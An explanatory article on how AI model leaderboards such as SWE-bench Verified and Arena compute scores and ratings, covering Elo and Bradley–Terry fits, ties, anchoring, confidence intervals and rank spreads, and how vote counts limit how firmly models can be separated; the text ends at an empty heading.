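# Keeping AI model leaderboards informative as new models enter and scoring rules change

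## What an AI leaderboard measures and what can distort it

An AI leaderboard is a public ranking of artificial intelligence models by a score that an operator computes under fixed rules. Most leaderboards today rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some operators score models on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Others ask people to compare two models' answers and vote.

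Benchmark results have long affected AI funding. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the best AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods on a 1987 US defence benchmark for turning speech into text, which helped bring on a 25-year drought in funding. A neural network's wide win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, ended the drought in 2012. Buyers now use rankings to choose models and funders use them to judge progress, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues note in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). Journalists use them as shorthand for which company is ahead. The voting site Arena, then called LMArena, told its users that their votes had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. A speaker at the conference AI Engineer (2026) described millions of dollars in prediction-market bets on Arena's rankings.

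### Two kinds of leaderboard

A task-based leaderboard scores each model on a set of tasks. A well-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented its 500 tasks, taken from a larger set called SWE-bench. Human annotators had checked that each task was solvable, with a clear description and correct tests. Every task starts from a real issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the AI system has to change the project's code so that the tests pass. The score, which SWE-bench labels "% Resolved", is the share of tasks solved. In a snapshot from 27 February 2026 that Xu and colleagues analysed, the leaderboard had 173 entries, and two tied for the lead at 79.2%, or 396 of the 500 tasks.

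An entry on that list usually combines a model with agent software, the program that passes files to the model and carries out its commands. Both leaders ran the same model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, in different agent software. The SWE-bench team also runs models in one deliberately plain program, mini-SWE-agent, so that readers can compare the models themselves. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 76.8% in that program. The 79.2% score therefore reflects both the model and its software, and a buyer who plans to use the model another way can't count on the same result.

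An arena ranks models by people's votes, without an answer key. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one before seeing the models' names. Each such comparison is called a battle. Votes that people cast after seeing the names do not count towards the ranking (Arena's *FAQ*). The company turns the remaining votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon.

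An arena rating measures people's preferences, so a model can write code that passes every test and still lose votes because people dislike its manner. Models with a manner people like also win votes for code that fails tests.

Composite indexes average several tests into one number. The Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The research group Epoch AI places results from 41 benchmarks on a single scale, using models that took several of the tests to estimate how hard each test is. An average over many tests depends less on the quirks of any one of them, but someone has to choose the weights, and different weights can rank the same models differently.

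### When a ranking is informative

A leaderboard is informative if its ranking predicts which model would do better on new tasks or with new users, and if changes in the ranking reflect changes in the models.

That definition does not require scores to carry over to new conditions, and there is some evidence that rankings can carry over when scores do not. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) examines why benchmarks drive progress despite their faults. A text of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt works, describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web images so that it would resemble ImageNet in little but size. They trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. Accuracy figures do not carry over in this way, even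 between similar datasets. The result is encouraging, but it concerns image classifiers that researchers retrained for each dataset, and language models whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are a harder case.

If a model drops three places because the operator changed the scoring formula, the drop does not reflect a change in the model, even if the new order is better.

### Noise in a score

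Most readers care about the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified as a sample of programming work in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, likewise treats the questions in any test as random draws from a much larger population of similar questions. A model's true score is the share of that population it would solve, which nobody can observe. Its observed score is the share of the test's tasks it solved. Sampling error is the difference between the two scores that results from which tasks happened to be drawn. If the test happens to include unusually many tasks in a model's strong areas, the model's observed score will be higher than its true score.

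The standard error is the typical size of that gap. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the formula is

SE = √( p (1 − p) / n )

where p is the observed score and n the number of tasks. A score of 79% on 500 tasks gives √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from 75.4% to 82.6%. The 95% describes the method. If someone drew many fresh sets of 500 tasks and built an interval from each, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true score. Since n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, in this case 2,000.

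The formula assumes independent draws, but the SWE-bench Verified tasks come from only 12 projects. A model that solves one task may well solve others from the same project, in which case the 500 tasks carry less information than 500 independent ones would. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

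Scores also vary by chance because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Repeated answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

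Whether that remaining part counts depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing a model for their own code needs to know its generalized accuracy.

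The gap between two entries' scores includes noise from both. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 79.2% and 76.8% in different software, a gap of 12 tasks. If the two results were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.6 points. But both entries faced the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones hard, which cancels some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, Miller's formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval from −1.2 to +6.0, so the gap could be due to chance. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were at least about 0.8. Even on a benchmark of a few thousand items, chance can often account for two points, according to the paper on *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations.

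A rank shows the order of scores but not the size of the gaps between them. The first four entries in the February snapshot solved 396, 396, 394 and 387 tasks. Third place is two tasks behind the joint leaders and seven ahead of fourth, but each gap appears as one step down the list. A rank also depends on other models' scores, so a model can fall from third to fifth even if its own score stays the same.

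### Holdouts and overfitting

Sampling error is due to chance and would exist even if nobody tried to do well on the test, whereas overfitting results from those efforts. A model overfits when it captures chance features of the data its developers used instead of the general pattern, and so does worse on new cases. The standard protection is a holdout, which is test data that developers keep out of training so that the model cannot memorise the answers.

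A holdout becomes less reliable as it is reused. If a team scores 50 designs on the same holdout and keeps the best, its choice depends on which design happened to suit those questions, even if none of them entered the training data. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, guards against this with two test sets. Competitors see a public ranking from one throughout the contest, and the organisers use the other only once, to decide the final result. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the two rankings in over one hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting, so reuse does not always do serious harm.

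SWE-bench Verified has a more basic weakness as a holdout because its tasks are public and come from public code that may already be in a model's training data. Arena avoids that problem because visitors keep typing new prompts. But voters' tastes stay fairly constant, and a developer can fit a model to them.

### One model's path to a public rank

A company that wants a new chat model on Arena's text leaderboard can test several unreleased variants before choosing one to release. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each variant gets its own anonymous label. Arena collects votes on it, reports the results privately and removes it. The company can also withdraw a variant early. It then releases the version it likes best, and the public may never learn how the others did. Even if all the variants were equally good, one would score highest by luck, and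 the company would probably pick that one. The rules are stricter for a model that is already public. Arena says it cannot stop the test once it has begun, and will publish the score.

Arena also shares conversation data from the tests with the developer to help it improve the model. The model may improve in general, or it may only get better at producing what Arena's voters like. The speaker at AI Engineer cited AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's worry that teams were using nested lists and emojis to do better on Arena instead of building better models.

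Scores are noisiest when a model is new. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it lists a score. On a listing from shortly before 22 November, an entry with 819 votes had a margin of ±21 points, which implies roughly ±19 at the 1,000-vote minimum. That is about the gap between first and fifth place. The leader at the time had a margin of ±10 from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up had ±5 from 20,779.

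When the company releases its model, Arena marks any score from the anonymous test as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should reduce the effect of earlier luck. Arena computes all ratings together, so the new model's wins and losses also affect the ratings of the models it meets. It takes some of the battles that other models would have had, and Arena may retire an older model from the same series. On a task-based leaderboard, a new entry leaves the other scores unchanged, but each extra competitor makes it more likely that the top score is due to luck, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. New entries are frequent, with 13 added to Arena's text leaderboard in September 2026 alone, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

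A model's score may change because the scoring rules do, even if the model stays the same. On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles it had inserted into ordinary one-model chats. It announced that it would also add such votes from previous months, which would shift some scores. Task-based scores change for similar reasons. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores in August after upgrading the AI models that grade answers, and according to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable. A benchmark can also lose its standing, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

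The operator that controls each of these steps has its own interests. Arena funds itself by selling evaluations to model labs, enterprises and developers, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. It decides which models to retire and how often each public model appears in battles, typically at equal rates but with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". This doesn't show that Arena favours anyone. Arena has published its ranking code and releases a fraction of its data, and outsiders can check the ratings against that fraction.

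## How votes are turned into ratings

A rating system ranks models from an arena's votes while allowing for the strength of their opponents. Counting wins would be simpler, but it would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena used Elo, borrowed from chess, when it launched in 2023, and has used the Bradley–Terry model since December of that year. Both use the same curve to turn a rating gap into a chance of winning, but they calculate ratings from the votes differently.

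### Elo ratings and the order of battles

Chess organisations have used the Elo system for over 60 years. Every player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives an expected score, which is the chance of winning if draws are impossible:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of players A and B. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one. After each game, A's rating moves according to the difference between the actual score S_A (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, ½ for a draw) and the expected one:

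new R_A = R_A + K (S_A − E_A)

B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. An upset moves both ratings much more than an expected win does. The constant K, known as the K-factor, scales these changes. Chess typically uses a K of 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

The final ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 with K = 32, and each wins one of two battles. If A wins the first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is now the favourite, with an expected score of 0.546, so it loses 17.5 points in the second battle and finishes at 998.5, about three points behind B. If the order is reversed, A finishes about three points ahead. Long streaks make the problem worse. With K = 16, a model that wins 60 battles in a row and then loses 40 ends more than 200 points behind an opponent it beat 60–40 overall.

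Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess because players improve and decline, but most language models stay the same from one battle to the next, so the order of their votes is only noise.

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this noise with simulated votes. They generated 1,000 battles between two models, A and B, with a fixed chance of A winning, reshuffled the results into as many as 10,000 orders, and computed Elo ratings for each order. When A's chance was 60% or more, a single order gave stable ratings. When it was close to 50%, the two ratings kept crossing, and a larger K-factor made the instability worse. Averaging over at least 100 orders largely removed the instability. In human votes on 400 prompts, ratings were likewise steady for two Flan-T5 models with a 64–36 split and volatile for two Dolly models with a 51–49 split.

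The same researchers tested transitivity, the property that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. In one simulation, A had a 75% chance against B, B had a 51% chance against C, and A never met C. With K = 1, Elo put C about 19 points above B, even averaged over 100 orders of the votes. With K = 16, it correctly put B above C, by about 8 points. The error at K = 1 came from the rating system, since the simulated voters were consistent by design. It probably arose because B lost points to A while C did not, and with such small steps C's rating had not yet fallen to B's level. No method can reliably order such a close pair from 1,000 battles, though, because a model with a 51% chance will win fewer than half of them about a quarter of the time.

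LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research organisation where Arena began, describes how Arena's founders also struggled at first to find a K-factor that kept ratings steady but let new models climb quickly. They settled on averaging Elo scores over 1,000 reshuffles of the votes. The averages were stable, but their confidence intervals were too wide because they reflected the instability of single Elo runs. In December 2023 the team replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry model.

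### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model a strength, written θ, and uses this formula for the chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

This is Elo's expected-score formula in different units, but the strengths are fitted differently. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates all the strengths together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed votes as probable as possible. In practice, a computer minimises the sum of −ln(p) over all battles, where p is the probability the formula gives to the result that occurred. The order of the votes no longer matters, because a sum is the same in any order.

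Elo can be seen as a rough version of the same calculation, since each update uses only the latest battle to take one small step towards a better fit. Arena notes in a technical post that such step-by-step scores never converge, while a fit to all the votes does, provided there is a true value to find. The step-by-step method has an advantage if models' strengths change because, unlike the full fit, it adapts. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also replaces Elo's updates with maximum likelihood, to stop rankings from depending on the order of the battles.

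To put strengths on the familiar chess scale, an operator multiplies them by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant such as 1,000. Arena's post describes this "purely cosmetic" step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, but that matches the chess scale only if strengths are measured in base-10 logarithms. The formula above uses natural logarithms, so multiplying by 400 would make every gap about 2.3 times too large. Many people still call the results Elo scores because they use the chess scale.

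Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C never meet. The strengths that make these results most likely give A a 60% chance of beating B, and B a 60% chance of beating C. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, which converts to a gap of about 70 points. A is therefore about 140 points above C. Adding gaps is the same as multiplying odds, so A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the rating model predicts that A would win 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69%, of their battles.

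Now suppose A and C do meet, and A wins only 60 of 100. No three strengths can produce 60% for all three pairs, so the fit can only be approximate. The best fit always makes each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which here is 120 for A, 100 for B and 80 for C. The gaps shrink to about 47 rating points each, which gives predictions of 57% for A against B, 57% for B against C and 63% for A against C. All three predictions are off by about three percentage points, although the order is right.

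If a model wins all its battles, its best-fitting strength is infinite, because a higher value always fits the votes better. Arena's post includes an optional penalty on large strengths, which keeps the estimates finite when there are few votes.

### Reading a gap

| Rating gap (points) | Expected share of battles won by the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 70 | 59.9% |
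| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

With ties counted as half a win, a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of battles, so someone who tried both models on 100 prompts would probably not notice the difference. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 implies a win share of 51.0%, before allowing for the uncertainty in both ratings.

### Why the scale needs an anchor

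Adding 500 points to every rating on a leaderboard leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. The votes determine only the differences between ratings, so the operator has to choose a fixed point for the scale, called an anchor. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

Ratings from separate fits therefore cannot be compared directly. In LMSYS's December 2023 table, GPT-4-Turbo led with 1,217 points. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the page for the company's ranking software, shows a sample fit to votes from 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124. GPT-4-Turbo's higher rating does not show that it is the better model, because the two fits cover different models and votes and nothing ties their scales together.

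Some choices of anchor also make old scores drift. Suppose an operator keeps the average rating at 1,000, and three models are rated 1,100, 1,000 and 900. If a new model enters 200 points above the best of them, every rating has to fall by 75 points to restore the average. The former leader drops to 1,025, although voters' opinion of it has not changed. Arena dealt with a version of this problem on its agent leaderboard, which scores models on signals from long working sessions. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies Arena's changelog, Arena has anchored those scores to a set of established models since 18 November 2026, so that a score does not drop just because the field average has changed.

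An anchor works only while the anchor model stays the same and voters keep judging it the same way. If voters come to dislike the anchor's style, holding it at 1,000 makes all the other models appear to improve. Two boards with a common anchor can still measure different things. The SciArena board (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the Bradley–Terry model, but its voters are researchers comparing answers to questions about scientific literature, and it strips out most formatting. A 50-point gap there reflects different preferences from a 50-point gap on Arena's text board.

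### Ties

The basic Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for ties, but Arena's voters have always been able to choose "tie" or "both are bad". *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three Arena datasets and found that draws made up roughly 30–40% of battles in each. On SciArena, the two options together received only 11% of votes.

When LMSYS adopted Bradley–Terry, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. SciArena does the same by duplicating every vote and giving one copy of each tie to each model. How ties are counted can change rating gaps considerably. If A wins 40 battles, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, counting ties as halves gives A a 60% share and a 70-point lead. Dropping the ties gives A 40 wins out of 60 and a 120-point lead.

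Counting a tie as half a win for each model is fair if a tie means that the models are equally good, but Tang and colleagues doubt that it does. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts and found that draws were 37% more likely on the easiest ones and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, where both models probably give the same right answer. Models with close ratings drew barely more often than models far apart. They then replayed the votes in order, predicting each battle before updating the ratings, and found that skipping the updates after draws improved predictions for all four rating systems they tried. The gain for Bradley–Terry was small, averaging 1.1% in relative terms, or roughly a rise from 46.5% to 47% of outcomes predicted. They measured it with step-by-step updates, so it may not carry over to a fit of all the votes together.

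There is also a case for keeping ties, because a buyer who wants to know how often users will be better off with A should count the prompts on which A and B do equally well. A third option is Davidson's model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used it alongside simpler rules in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. They found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, compared with 35% between unrelated models, which fits the view that ties depend on how similar the answers are.

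Arena's mix of votes has also shifted. Arena now inserts battles into ordinary chats and lets users skip them. It discards the skipped battles, and every vote it keeps from this source has a winner. Combining these votes with others that include many ties will tend to widen the gaps between ratings, even if users' preferences have not changed.

### What the model assumes

Bradley–Terry assumes that one number captures a model's strength against every opponent, so it cannot represent cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of battles, the best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

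The assumption is also stricter than transitivity, because the sizes of the gaps have to add up. Bakshi and colleagues checked this on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For each pair of models, they compared the head-to-head result with the result implied by how both models did against shared opponents. For unrelated models the two matched almost exactly. A line fitted through the pairs, in log-odds, had a slope of 0.99, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rule breaks down for closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive battles against a smaller model from the same family, while shared opponents implied 60.3%. Cycles seem to matter little in these votes, since statistical models built to capture them predicted held-out votes almost no better than single ratings did. So a single rating works well for the comparison most readers make,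 between models from different companies.

The rating model also assumes that strengths stay fixed. A company can change the model behind its online service without telling anyone, so LMSYS began to list dated versions of GPT-4 separately. The March 2023 version was rated 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies a 57% win rate for the older one against the newer one. LMSYS could not tell at first whether users really preferred the older version, because it had left the site in late June and had never been compared with models added later. The users and their prompts might also have changed. The team brought it back to collect new votes, and after 1,000 of them it was still doing well.

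Ratings can move when users or their prompts change, even if every model stays the same. Suppose A beats B on 80% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts. If visitors submit both kinds equally often, A wins 60% overall and leads by 70 points. If coding falls to a quarter of prompts, A wins 50% and the lead disappears. A rating describes the average vote from a particular crowd, which can change. For example, according to Arena, the inserted battles brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding.

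Voters also differ in care and skill, but the standard model treats their votes alike. Liu and colleagues add a term for each voter's ability and estimate it together with the models' ratings. This would be hard on an open site like Arena, which by January 2024 had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, too few to judge individual voters' reliability with much confidence.

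Chiang and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that the assumptions are false. Even if they are, the fitted strengths converge, as votes accumulate, on those whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, and valid intervals can still be calculated for them. A rating then summarises how a model did across a whole field of opponents, and it can be useful even if it is a few points off for any one pair.

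### Arena-Rank

Arena, then called LMArena, released its ranking code on 18 December 2025 as a Python package named Arena-Rank, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It replaced code in an older repository that, according to LMArena, nobody had maintained since the company left LMSYS.

The package takes a table with one row per battle, giving the two models and the winner, and returns a rating for each model with upper and lower bounds. It can reweight battles so that models with fewer of them are treated fairly, and it can add terms for features such as answer style. It runs more than 30 times faster than the old code, partly because it computes the bounds from a formula instead of refitting the ratings to many resampled sets of votes. Nothing in it is specific to AI, and LMArena's examples include professional basketball and the video game Super Smash Bros.

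Arena removes some votes before the package receives the table of battles. In July 2025 it was discarding around 10% of votes because they came from heavily repeated prompts, and up to 4% because the user had tried to find out which model was answering. In September 2025 it also began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. These choices could affect ratings as much as the fitting method does, although Arena reported only minimal changes in the rankings when it applied its filters more consistently in January 2026.

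## How sure a rank is

Arena prints a margin beside each rating. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 1,527 ±10 means a 95% confidence interval from 1,517 to 1,537. Putting a margin on a rank is harder, because a model's rank depends on the ratings of nearby models as well as its own.

### Two ways to calculate an interval

Arena used to calculate its intervals with the bootstrap, which estimates noise by reusing the votes. A computer picks battles at random from the real ones until the new set is as large as the original. It can pick the same battle more than once, so some battles are repeated and others are left out. The computer then fits the ratings to the new set and repeats the whole process, perhaps 1,000 times. Each model ends up with 1,000 slightly different ratings, and cutting off the lowest 25 and the highest 25 leaves a 95% interval. The method needs little theory, but the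 refitting makes it slow.

In July 2025 Arena adopted a closed-form method, in which a formula gives the interval after a single fit. Each battle adds some information about a model's strength, equal to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of winning. An even battle adds 0.25. A battle that the model has a 90% chance of winning adds only 0.09, because the result is nearly certain beforehand. The standard error of a rating is then roughly

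SE ≈ 173.7 / √( sum of p(1 − p) over the model's battles )

where 173.7 converts strengths to rating points. This is a shortcut that treats the opponents' ratings as exactly known. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, use a version of it because it is quick to compute. Arena's software does the longer calculation, which also works out how the errors in different ratings vary together and so allows for the opponents' uncertainty.

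If a model mostly meets opponents of about its own strength, the shortcut gives a 95% margin of about 681 / √n points, where n is the number of votes the model has. The figures in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's boards, fit this rule fairly well. In the week to 22 November, the rule gives ±10.4 for Carbon's 4,262 votes, and Arena showed ±10. The rule gives ±2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6's 84,188 votes, and Arena showed ±3. The opponents' uncertainty probably accounts for more of the margin when a model has that many votes.

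Margins shrink slowly as votes come in. In early September Claude Fable 5.1 had a margin of ±11 from 2,906 votes, according to IT之家. By late November it had almost eight times as many votes and a margin of ±5.

Both methods assume that votes are independent draws from one population of voters and prompts. One person who votes 50 times probably adds less information than 50 people who vote once each, so the reported margins may be too small. The margins also leave out any error that pushes many votes the same way, such as a shared preference for long answers. When Arena started counting the battles it inserts into ordinary chats, it expected the extra votes to tighten its intervals. Extra votes do that even if they come from a different mix of people and prompts than the old ones.

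### How many votes it takes to separate two models

If voters compare A only with B and every vote picks a winner, the margin on the gap between their ratings is again about 681 / √n, where n is now the number of those votes. Making the margin smaller than a 10-point gap takes (681 / 10)² votes, or about 4,600. A 2-point gap is one-fifth the size, so it takes 25 times as many votes, or about 116,000.

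Even these numbers are a little optimistic. If the true gap is 10 points, the gap measured after 4,600 votes will be below 10 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. An 80% chance of excluding zero requires about twice as many votes.

| True gap (points) | Head-to-head votes for a margin equal to the gap | Head-to-head votes for an 80% chance of excluding zero |
|---|---|---|
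| 50 | 190 | 390 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 7 | 9,500 | 19,300 |
| 2 | 116,000 | 237,000 |

Few pairs on a real board have met that often. With 427 models and 9.2 million votes, Arena averages about 100 votes per pair, and many older models never overlapped with newer ones. Arena mostly compares two models by their results against others, which takes more votes. If A and B each play only well-measured opponents, the error in the gap between them combines the errors of both ratings, and each model needs about 9,300 battles before the margin on the gap falls to 10 points. The total is about 18,500 votes, four times the head-to-head number, although those votes also help to rate the opponents.

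In early September the top two text models were Claude Fable 5, at 1,507 ±5, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,505 ±4. Together they had about 99,000 votes against all opponents. Confirming a 2-point gap would take more votes than that, even if every vote came from a head-to-head battle between the two. By 22 November they had about 130,000 votes and Fable 5 led by one point, but newer models had passed both. On a board that changes this fast, newer models may overtake a close pair before there are enough votes to tell which of the two is better.

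The November leaders were not clearly separated either. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, their margins of ±10 and ±5 combine to √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. The interval for Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon therefore runs from −4 to +18.

### Arena's rank spread

Arena once let models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose whole intervals lay above its own. Under that rule, four models would have shared first place on 22 November, and the next six would have shared third.

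Arena now gives each model a raw rank and a rank spread. The raw rank is the model's place when models are sorted by rating, with no ties. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst rank the model could have, given all the models' intervals. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end.

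Carbon's interval ran from 1,517 to 1,537. No other model's interval started above 1,537, so Carbon's best possible rank was 1. Two other models, Argon and Gemini 4 Neon, had intervals that ended above 1,517, so Carbon's worst possible rank was 3. Neon's interval was almost as wide but lower, where many models had similar scores, and its possible ranks covered at least the whole top ten.

| Raw rank | Model | Rating | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
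|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ±10 | 1,517–1,537 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ±5 | 1,515–1,525 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,513 ±9 | 1,504–1,522 | 1 | 10 or lower |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1,511 ±6 | 1,505–1,517 | 1 | 9 or lower |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 ±6 | 1,500–1,512 | 3 | 10 or lower |

These spreads count only the top ten models. A model below tenth place would need a margin of more than 14 points to change the first two rows. Carbon's lower end and Muse Wonder's upper end both round to 1,517, so a difference of a fraction of a point could make Carbon's worst rank 4.

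As worded, Arena's formula for the worst rank mistakenly counts the model itself, because it includes all models whose upper end is above this model's lower end. It would give even a model far ahead of the rest a worst rank of 2, and it would put the last of 45 models 46th. Arena's plain-language explanation refers to "all other models", which is the sensible reading. That reading also fits the spreads listed in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro has a spread of 1 to 1 and the last of the 45 models has a spread ending at 45.

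Arena also tells readers that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule produces too many ties. Carbon's spread ends at 3 and Claude Opus 5.5's starts at 3, so they count as tied, even though Carbon's lowest plausible rating is five points above the highest for Opus 5.5. The interval for the difference between two models' ratings is a better guide when choosing between them.

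Raw ranks have the opposite fault, because they can separate models with equal scores. In the following week's figures from IT之家, a new version of Neon and Muse Wonder both had 1,512 points, but one ranked third and the other fourth.

### Why separate intervals do not guarantee a whole ranking

A ranking depends on the ratings of all the models at once, and even one model's rank spread uses the intervals of all the others. On a board of 45 models, about two of the 95% intervals should miss the true value. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 45 intervals were right would be 0.95 to the power 45, or about 10%. Errors on an arena aren't independent, since every battle affects two ratings, but this dependence doesn't bring the chance back to 95%.

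The simplest remedy is to widen every interval. Splitting the 5% error allowance equally among 45 models raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 3.26, so a margin of ±5 becomes ±8.3. There is then at least a 95% chance that all 45 intervals contain their true values, and at least the same chance that all the rank spreads built from them are correct. Bringing the margins back to ±5 would take 2.8 times as many votes.

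Neuhof and Benjamini aim for a more modest guarantee, that each model's rank interval, taken alone, contains its true rank at least 95% of the time. For each model, they test whether each other model is significantly better, and then whether it is significantly worse. The best rank is one plus the number that are better, and the worst rank is the total number of models minus the number that are worse. To limit the false alarms that so many tests would produce, they use Holm's procedure, which sorts the tests from strongest evidence to weakest and sets the strictest standard for the first. With 44 opponents, the strongest result must have a probability below 0.025 / 44, or about 0.0006, of arising by chance. The next must be below 0.025 / 43, and so on until a test fails.

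They applied this to a public Arena dataset, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles each, and compared the results with Arena's rank spreads. The two ranges were the same for 23 models, including the top ten. The error-controlled intervals were wider for 21 models and narrower for one. Most differences were one to three places. The largest was for Claude Sonnet 4, which had an Arena spread of 27 to 32 and an error-controlled interval of 25 to 35.

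Arena's rule does this well partly because requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict test. Two models with margins of ±5 must be more than 10 points apart before their intervals separate, while the margin on the difference in their scores is only about ±7. This strictness offsets some of the effect of multiple testing, though not reliably. The full board also has almost ten times as many models, some with far fewer votes, so the agreement may be worse there.

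Because of the winner's curse, even the guarantee for each model's rank doesn't apply to a model chosen for its rank, such as the leader.

Bootstrapping the ranks directly gives unreliable intervals when models are equally good. If two models tie for first, either could be ranked first or second, so a correct interval must include both ranks. But one of them will be ahead in the data by luck, and resamples of those data tend to keep it ahead. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap rank intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Their own method stayed at 98% with ties. Leaderboards have many near ties, though exact ties may be rare.

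More votes do not show how a model will rank on a different kind of task. To estimate that, Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a rank interval for each task, then trim the most extreme ends to get a range for a new task of a similar kind. They tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, using results for 15 models. In high-school macroeconomics the models fell into distinct groups, while in abstract algebra their rank intervals overlapped almost completely. The trimmed ranges are narrow, but the researchers' settings guarantee only that a range will contain a model's rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time.

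Boards for single categories also have few votes. On Arena's coding board in early September, Muse Spark 1.2 had 935 votes and a margin of ±20, twice its margin on the overall text board. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) shares information between categories. It puts the ratings in a table, with categories as rows and models as columns, and assumes that a few underlying abilities explain the whole table (a low-rank structure). A model's votes on maths prompts then help to estimate its coding rating. On Arena data covering ten categories and thirty models, when votes were scarce, the method identified the top models more accurately than fitting each category separately. It also widens its intervals so that they hold jointly, and labels each model as in the top group, outside it or unresolved. It will probably do worst with a model that has one unusual strength, because the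 shared pattern pulls that model's estimated rating back towards the rest.

### How few votes can decide first place

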